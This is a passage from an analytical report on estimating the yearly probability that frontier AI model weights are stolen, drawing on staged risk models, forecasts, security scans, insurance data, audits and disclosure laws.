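Each of these choices can be reasonable, depending on the developer. The leaks may be the most relevant evidence available for a developer that lets customers host the model on their own premises, but they are the wrong events to count for one that gives copies to nobody.

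### Multiplying the stages of a theft

An analyst can avoid counting thefts by breaking a theft into stages and estimating each one:

P(theft) = P(tries) × P(gets in) × P(reaches the weights) × P(copies them out)

Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous stage. The ranges below are invented and apply to one state attacking one developer over one year.

| Stage | Range | Midpoint | What outside data can add |
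|---|---|---|---|
| The state tries | 50–95% | 72.5% | Some evidence of motive, such as the value of the model |
| It gets into the developer's systems | 30–90% | 60% | Scans, leaked keys and breaches at suppliers |
| It reaches the weights | 10–60% | 35% | Almost nothing |
| It copies them out before anyone stops it | 20–80% | 50% | At most a rough idea of the model's size |

Multiplying the midpoints gives 7.6%, the lowest values 0.3%, and the highest values 41%. The highest result is therefore 137 times the lowest, although no stage varies by more than a factor of six.

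The four stages are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest. A Monte Carlo simulation allows for this by drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the four and repeating this thousands of times. If the stages are independent and every value in a range is equally likely, about nine in ten results fall within a narrower range of 2% to 18%. But a developer that is careless about its network is probably careless about access to its weights too, which would make very low and very high results more common.

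The formula also covers only one attacker. If three states each had an independent 7.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.924³, or about 21%.

RAND's feasibility scores would need adjusting before they could supply numbers for the middle stages. Each score already includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so multiplying it by the chance that the attacker tries would count willingness twice. The scores also assume a victim with only basic protection.

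The chance that a state tries to steal weights depends on what it would gain. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that another country might pay over $100 million for a stolen model, but doubts that the weights have much resale value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model. Outsiders can track the gap between open and closed models, but they may not know that an unreleased model exists, so they have the least evidence about a state's motive to steal what may be the most attractive target.

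### Getting the numbers from experts

Recent work on AI risk uses the same kind of decomposition, with experts estimating the numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. It further breaks down the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

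For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer and combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. The intervals show how unsure an expert is about a number in the model, so they don't cover the possibility that the model omits a route of attack.

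The results are about how much AI increases the damage from cyberattacks, so they can't be used as probabilities of weight theft. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attempts has no upper limit. Estimates of weight theft probably have the same problem, since the yearly risk also depends on the number of attempts.

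Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of experts. The models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but their quantities were often lower and their estimates expressed less uncertainty. Agreement between the models and the experts would not show that either group was right, and there are no outcomes for weight theft to check them against. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

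*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors in a risk, with a probability distribution for each factor and links between those that affect one another. The links could account for a careless developer being weak at several stages at once. The paper argues that such networks suit unprecedented events because they don't need a record of past failures. They could therefore produce a probability of weight theft, but without such a record nobody can test whether it is accurate. The paper describes the inputs as "plausible ranges rather than calibrated frequentist probabilities".

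Experts could also estimate how much a piece of public evidence should change the estimated risk of theft. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) did something similar with AI test results. The researchers told experts to assume that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying malware without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had help from a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. A similar study of weight theft could describe two developers that differ only in their scan results and ask experts how likely a state would be to break into each.

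Experts can be asked about different scenarios in much the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Asking experts for the risk of weight theft at a developer with SL2 protection and at one with SL4 would show how much they think the stronger protection reduces the risk, even if they disagree about how high the risk is.

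### What forecasters have said about weight theft

There are few published forecasts of weight theft, and most come from very small groups. Some of the forecast questions count any theft, while others count only thefts that become public or have a named culprit.

The most direct estimate comes from a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The market, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…*, covers Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It resolves as yes if, before 2027, one of them discloses a cyberattack in which it believes the attackers stole a proprietary model's weights. The attack must have happened after the market opened. In May 2026 the price implied a 41% chance of a yes.

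With four developers and almost eight months left, the market's 41% corresponds to a yearly rate of about 18% per developer. That is twice the 9% upper limit from the rule of three, which is the fairer comparison here because the market and the public record both count only thefts that become known. Traders may have had good reasons to expect a worse year than the previous four, but small bets could also move the price. An automated trader that put the overall chance at 18% lowered the price from 43.3% to 39.6% by betting 78 units of play money. Its estimate corresponds to a yearly rate of about 7% per developer, which is consistent with the public record.

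Some market prices hardly count as forecasts. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*, which runs until 2030, stood at 50%. Only three people had traded, so this was probably close to its opening price.

The forecasting site Metaculus has posted questions about particular models. In September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance on *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* (2026), a question about whether the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face took any OpenAI weights. The figure is low partly because the theft must have happened and someone must confirm it before 2027.

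An older question shows how much the exact event matters. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would release OPT-175B, a large model that Meta had shared with selected researchers. The 57 forecasters gave this a 1% chance by the start of 2023, and it didn't happen. About two months later, LLaMA leaked after Meta had shared it in a similar way. Anyone who had used the 1% as a general estimate for Meta's restricted models would not have expected that leak.

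Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* (2024) includes a broader question about whether any frontier developer's weights will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. A leak by a customer could make the answer yes without anyone breaking into the developer. Only six people had made a forecast by December 2024.

Security professionals seem more worried about theft by states. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Respondents showed "strong consensus" on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that security was far from stopping a state. People who attend such workshops may be better informed than most forecasters, but they may also have gone because they were already worried. In the scenario itself, China steals the leading US model in early 2027, but this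 is one step in a detailed story and doesn't give a probability of theft by then.

Dean also adds a number that RAND's security levels lack. In Dean's version, a developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class that spends less than two months trying to steal the weights. An attacker could make six such attempts in a year. If the attempts were independent, a developer that just met this definition would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of losing its weights to that attacker within the year.

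### How far should a scan move the estimate?

To update an estimate of weight theft, an analyst needs the likelihood ratio for weight theft. The ratio for ordinary breaches may be very different, because many criminals pick victims by their visible security faults and states don't. If 12% of developers whose weights were stolen by states had been flagged for such faults beforehand, compared with 10% of other developers, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2.

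No published study has measured this ratio for state attackers, so a value near 1 is a judgement about how states choose their targets. But evidence suggests that an indicator's predictive value varies even between types of ordinary incident. Marsh McLennan found that slow patching increased the risk of an incident by less than Bitsight had seen for ransomware alone. TLS faults were also linked to ransomware, but appeared less closely linked to the incidents in Marsh McLennan's data, for reasons it could not determine. Sarabi and colleagues found that ransomware victims differ from victims of cyber incidents in general. Spy agencies presumably differ from ransomware gangs more than types of criminal differ from one another.

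The table shows how much the choice of ratio matters for three starting estimates of a developer's yearly risk.

| Starting estimate | Flagged, ratio 7.8 | Not flagged, ratio 0.24 | Flagged, ratio 1.2 | Not flagged, ratio 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 29% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 31% | 78% | 9.9% | 35% | 31% |

An analyst who wrongly used the likelihood ratio for criminals would lower a 5% risk to 1.3% after a clean scan, when the correct figure would be 4.9%. For a government deciding whether a developer needs help, this false reassurance is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, which at least leads someone to take a closer look.

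Scan results also call for caution because they mainly inform one stage of a theft, the chance that an attacker gets in. In the example, that chance had a midpoint of 60% for a state, so even a scan showing that the state was certain to get in would raise the estimate only from 7.6% to 12.7%, a factor of 1.67. An amateur might start with a 5% chance of getting in, so the same discovery could multiply the risk by 20. Bad scan results should therefore raise an estimate for amateurs much more than one for states. The main exception is if visible faults are also a sign of weak protection around the weights, as the idea of security immaturity suggests.

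A single discovery can matter more than an overall score. The token that Wiz found gave access to about 1,000 private models, so an attacker who found it before the company cancelled it would have completed two stages at once. An analyst should raise the estimate sharply after such a discovery and lower it once the company has replaced the token and checked whether anyone used it.

Several faults can share a cause, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied. Three indicators with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 8 if they were independent, but if all three reflect the same neglected server or overworked team, the right ratio may be close to 2. Gallagher Re found that most of Bitsight's scores overlapped, which suggests that this problem is common.

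### When a ranking is enough

An analyst can sometimes tell which of two developers is more at risk without knowing either probability. Suppose a state is twice as likely to get into developer A as into developer B, and the other stages are the same for both. A's risk is then twice B's, whether the probabilities are 2% and 1% or 40% and 20%. The order doesn't depend on how often states try or how many thefts become public, as long as these affect both developers equally.

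The two developers are unlikely to have exactly the same chances at the other stages. If each developer's chances at the two hidden stages are drawn separately from the ranges above, A is riskier only about 80% of the time. A smaller visible difference is much weaker evidence of which developer is riskier. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies rated 700 to 750 were 1.1 times as likely to have an incident as those rated 750 or more. If that ratio applied to the chance of getting in, the company with the lower rating would be riskier about 54% of the time.

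Ranking two developers by their risk of weight theft is therefore defensible when the visible difference in their security is large, the analyst has found a similar share of each developer's machines, and attackers have about the same reason to target both. These conditions are easiest to meet when the attackers are criminals who will take whatever they can get, and hardest when a state is choosing between the developer of the best model and a competitor a year behind. In the state's case, the difference in motive could outweigh any difference in security.

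Comparing a developer with its own past avoids some of these problems. If the security of its public servers has become much worse over six months and its models are no more valuable than before, its risk has probably risen, even if nobody can say what it was before or what it is now. The analyst still has to check that the scoring formula and the list of machines haven't changed.

Some decisions need only a ranking of developers by risk. A government agency with time to inspect two developers out of eight can use the ranking to choose which two. But a regulator can't use a ranking to decide whether a developer's risk is below 1% a year, because even the developer ranked safest could be far above that limit.

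## How much would inside information improve the estimate?

Inside information would help most with estimating the chances that a thief reaches the weights and copies them out, the two stages of a theft that outside data barely cover. In the invented example of a state attacking one developer, those stages ranged from 10% to 60% and from 20% to 80%, and the final estimate ranged from 0.3% to 41%. If an inspector with full access found tight controls at both stages, narrowing the ranges to 10–20% and 20–30%, the final estimate would range from 0.3% to 5.1%, and multiplying the midpoints would give 1.6%. If the inspector found weak controls instead (50–60% and 70–80%), the midpoints would give 18%.

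The two findings differ by a factor of 11. A scan showing that the state was certain to get in would have raised the original estimate by a factor of only 1.67. This assumes that the inspector reads the controls correctly. There is much less evidence that inside data predict real breaches better than outside data do.

### Five facts worth knowing

| Inside fact | What it would change in an estimate |
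|---|---|
| Number of copies of the weights, including old versions and customers' copies | The chance that an intruder finds a poorly protected one |
| Number of people and machines that can read the weights | The risk from insiders and from stolen staff logins |
| How closely the developer monitors access and outgoing data | The chance of stopping a theft in progress, and the value of a clean record |
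| Results of attack tests aimed at the weights | The chance of passing several stages in a row |
| Incidents the developer has not disclosed | The base rate, and the estimate of how often intruders get in |

The first two are simple counts, but they could change the estimate a lot. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so for an outsider. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 18% if there are 200 such people and 2% if there are 20.

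Research on ordinary networks also suggests that how much there is to attack can matter more than how well it is protected. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of security measures and real incidents. In one, the number of addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

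Attack tests are valuable because they show whether the defences work together. In interviews for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a breach response expert wanted insurers to see the reports from hired attackers. A cyber operations specialist thought knowing how well a company's controls worked would be more useful than knowing which ones it had.

Suppose that half of all developers have strong security and a 1% yearly risk of weight theft, while the other half have weak security and a 10% risk. The risk for a developer chosen at random is 5.5%. If testers can reach the weights at 80% of the weak developers and 20% of the strong ones, the estimate for a developer rises to 8.2% when they succeed and falls to 2.8% when they fail. A test would be this informative only if it resembled the attack whose risk is being estimated.

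### What insurance questionnaires predict

Insurers have the best data on whether internal facts predict incidents, because they ask customers about their controls and later see their claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023) matched questionnaire answers from the broker's customers with US claims and notices from November 2020 to November 2021. It divided the incident rate among companies without a control by the rate among companies with it.

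The table shows four of the controls. The AUCs are calculated from the other two columns, assuming that 2.35% of companies had an incident, as in Marsh McLennan's study of Bitsight ratings.

| Control | Companies reporting it | Risk without it, relative to risk with it | AUC from this answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on the company's systems | 96% | 5.58 | 58% |
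| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 60% |
| A security centre that monitors for unauthorised access | 88% | 2.19 | 56% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 | 56% |

Enforcing secure settings has the largest ratio of any control, but it isn't the best one for telling companies apart, because nearly all of them claim to do it. A "yes" lowers a 2.35% risk only to 2.0%, while a rare "no" raises it to 11%. A leading AI developer would almost certainly answer "yes", so an analyst would learn very little from the answer.

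None of these answers alone is clearly more predictive than an outside rating, since the bands in the Bitsight study could have an AUC of up to 69%. A model that combined answers to the hundreds of questions in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire would probably do better. But the broker tested each control separately and warns against multiplying the ratios, because companies with one good control tend to have others.

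Yes-or-no answers about multifactor login can easily mislead. Companies that required it for administrators' accounts had slightly more incidents than companies that didn't (a ratio of 0.85). Those that required it for remote access, administrators and their most sensitive systems had a lower risk, by a factor of 1.44. A developer's claim to use multifactor login would therefore be weak evidence of a low risk of weight theft unless we knew that it covered every route to the weights.

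Simple answers have also become less informative. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of companies with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% in two years. The share using software that detects intrusions on individual computers rose from 82% to 91%. Insurers now demand many of these controls, so companies have a strong reason to adopt them and to say they have.

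Measures of how thoroughly a company uses a control still distinguish companies. According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the likelihood of a breach was 10% lower for each additional 25 percentage points of laptops and workstations with detection software. A company with the software on all its machines would therefore be about 27% less likely to be breached (1 − 0.9³) than one with it on a quarter of them. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal does little to keep an intruder out, so this probably reflects better management in general. These differences are modest, and Marsh McLennan sells advice on such controls.

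### Do inside data beat outside data?

None of the studies described here runs the same model on both outside and inside data for the same companies and compares the results. Marsh McLennan is well placed to do this because it has used both outside ratings and questionnaire answers. Gallagher Re expects insurers to add data from inside customers' networks but to keep external scanning as a central tool.

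Woods and Seymour found that the two strongest predictors across the 18 studies they reviewed were the size and condition of a company's exposed systems and how quickly it installs patches. Outsiders can partly measure both. The comparison is biased toward outside data, though, because researchers have mostly studied what scans can reach, and few of the studies measured access control or monitoring. Woods and Seymour describe a choice between good data on part of a network, from scans, and poor data on all of it, from questionnaires that rely on companies' own answers. Both researchers have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data are among those they reviewed.

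Inside data can even mislead. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies that asked about 20 security measures. Among the 993 companies studied, those with more measures reported more incidents. Presumably, some had added measures after an attack and others had more to steal. Gandal and Moore (2026) later found that attacked companies went on to adopt more kinds of security measures than companies that had not been attacked.

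Gandal and colleagues used a 2017 government security directive to separate cause from effect. Companies that had fully implemented it probably had more protection in place before the incidents in the survey, which happened in 2019 or later. With this adjustment, more measures meant fewer incidents. For the riskiest companies, adopting six basic measures lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

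That is a ratio of about 1.9, a little below the ratios in the table of insurance answers. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because an "incident" here included any attack the company had to handle, even an unsuccessful one. Only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported harm. The method also assumes that fully implementing the directive affected incidents only through the number of measures, but a company that follows a 140-page directive closely may be more careful in other ways.

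An analyst with inside access to AI developers would face the same timing problem. A long list of new controls could mean that a developer is well protected, or that it recently discovered an intruder. Knowing when and why the developer introduced the controls would help the analyst tell which.

Results against ordinary criminals also don't carry over fully to determined attackers. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Google accounts in which login checks on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted ones. Targeted attacks got through about four times as often (24% against 6%), and most of the people behind them were presumably less capable than a leading state agency.

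### Certificates and unchecked answers

Customers that rely on questionnaires often doubt the answers. *Joint CyentiaRiskRecon Research Reveals the Need for Third Party Risk Management Programs*, a 2020 survey of 154 risk managers by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, found that 81% of companies had at least three quarters of their suppliers claim to meet every security requirement. Only 14% were highly confident that suppliers met them. RiskRecon sells outside ratings, so it benefits when customers distrust questionnaires.

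Insurance applicants have a financial reason to exaggerate their security, because better security can earn a discount. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) examines when an insurer should pay to check their claims about it. It is cheap to check only after an applicant files for a loss, and the threat of a check may keep applicants honest. This approach would work badly for weight theft, because the developer may never file for the loss, and if it does, the weights have already been copied.

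A certificate adds a check by an outside examiner, but certified companies still suffer breaches. The retailer Target said it had met the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing its customers' card details. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, had also passed its assessment before the breach it announced in January 2009. Visa later took Heartland off its list of compliant companies. If certifiers withdraw certificates after a breach, the record will make certification look more protective than it was.

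Two cases can't show that certificates are useless, since certified companies might have had more breaches without them. Systematic evidence is scarce. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security.

### From a few weeks' access to continuous inspection

An audit can provide more information than a certificate if the auditor can choose what to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can support. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the upper three levels depend on investment.

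| Level | Time and cost | Feasible from | What it could establish about weight security | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Now | Glaring gaps between policies and documents for one product | Weak storage behind a well-protected product |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Basic control failures, and policies not followed, in the areas examined | Systems outside the sample, and deliberate concealment |
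| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Whether all important security protocols work as described | Sabotaged monitoring and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | The same, even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

An AAL-1 audit would hardly change an estimate of the risk of weight theft, because it mostly tests one system through its normal interface and relies on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public service well while leaving training systems, weight storage or internal code more exposed. An auditor could also approve the main model's storage but overlook a custom version held in a customer's data centre.

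AAL-2 is the first level at which an analyst would learn much about the security of model weights. The auditors interview staff, read internal records and past incident reports, and check whether practice matches policy. They still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is hiding anything. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and AAL-1 as the minimum for the rest. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain business if the recommendation were adopted, although the paper's reasoning doesn't depend on who they work for.

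Evaluators who work inside a company for long periods could notice changes that a yearly audit would miss. Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. How much these evaluators help in estimating the risk of theft will depend on whether they can inspect access to the weights as well as the models' behaviour.

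### What developers now have to disclose

Under current laws, regulators get more information than the public does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware that holds them, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and report a serious breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The public gets at most a summary that leaves out details that would weaken the defences.

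California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They may remove details for security reasons but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. The law doesn't require an outside audit.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report the theft under that definition. Individual reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

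New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on checking but is voluntary. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. An external auditor could supply much of the missing evidence about weights, but the audits may not cover them. An analyst should see the scope of the first audits before relying heavily on a company's signature.

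### Does disclosure help the thief?

Developers object to sharing inside information because published details could help an attacker plan, and because anyone who receives access becomes another target. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) accepts that even general information about a company's security architecture carries a risk. It adds that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally pass knowledge from one to another.

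*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among the risks of letting in evaluators. Google supported that work, and people from AI developers took part in its workshops, but the concern has a real basis. METR, the kind of organisation that receives such access, had two security incidents in 2026.

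Much of this risk comes from testing models remotely, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) names model theft as one of the dangers. Someone auditing weight security needs to see access lists, logs, test reports and storage systems, which they can do at the developer's offices on the developer's machines. They don't need a copy of the model or a way to query it. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and access only to the information each person needs. The auditor still leaves knowing where the defences are weak, so a state might try to recruit the auditor instead of an employee.

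Other industries already accept that trade. Tlaie and Farrell note that the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and relevant data. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, while the public receives a redacted version. They also want auditors to count it against a developer if it refuses access without a good reason.

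A redacted summary could still improve an estimate considerably. It could include a range for the number of people who can copy the weights, the class of attacker imitated in the latest test, and whether the testers broke in. A capable state would learn little from knowing that between 20 and 50 people can copy the weights. A successful break-in is more sensitive, because attackers would learn that a way in exists, so the developer should have a chance to fix the problem before the auditor publishes the result.

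### What inside access would still miss

Even complete records contain only what the developer noticed. With no publicly known thefts in 32 developer-years, the upper limit on the yearly risk was 8.9% if every theft became public. If developers instead detect half of all thefts and disclose 30% of those they detect, only 15% of thefts become public, and the limit rises to about 60% (8.9% divided by 0.15). If an auditor then read every developer's private records and found no thefts, the limit would fall only to about 18%, because half of all thefts would still go undetected.

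Some of the risk also lies in other companies' systems. Hu et al. (2022) found that data breaches could be predicted better from a company's internal factors and its supplier network together than from the internal factors alone. An auditor confined to a developer's offices might see the contract with a cloud provider but not how many of the provider's staff could access the machines.

The developer's records also contain little information about who is planning an attack. An intelligence agency may know that a rival state has recruited an employee or bought an unknown software flaw, but be unable to tell the developer without exposing its source. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information. Until governments are involved, an auditor may be able to judge how difficult the weights are to steal, but will have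 to guess how much effort attackers are putting into stealing them.
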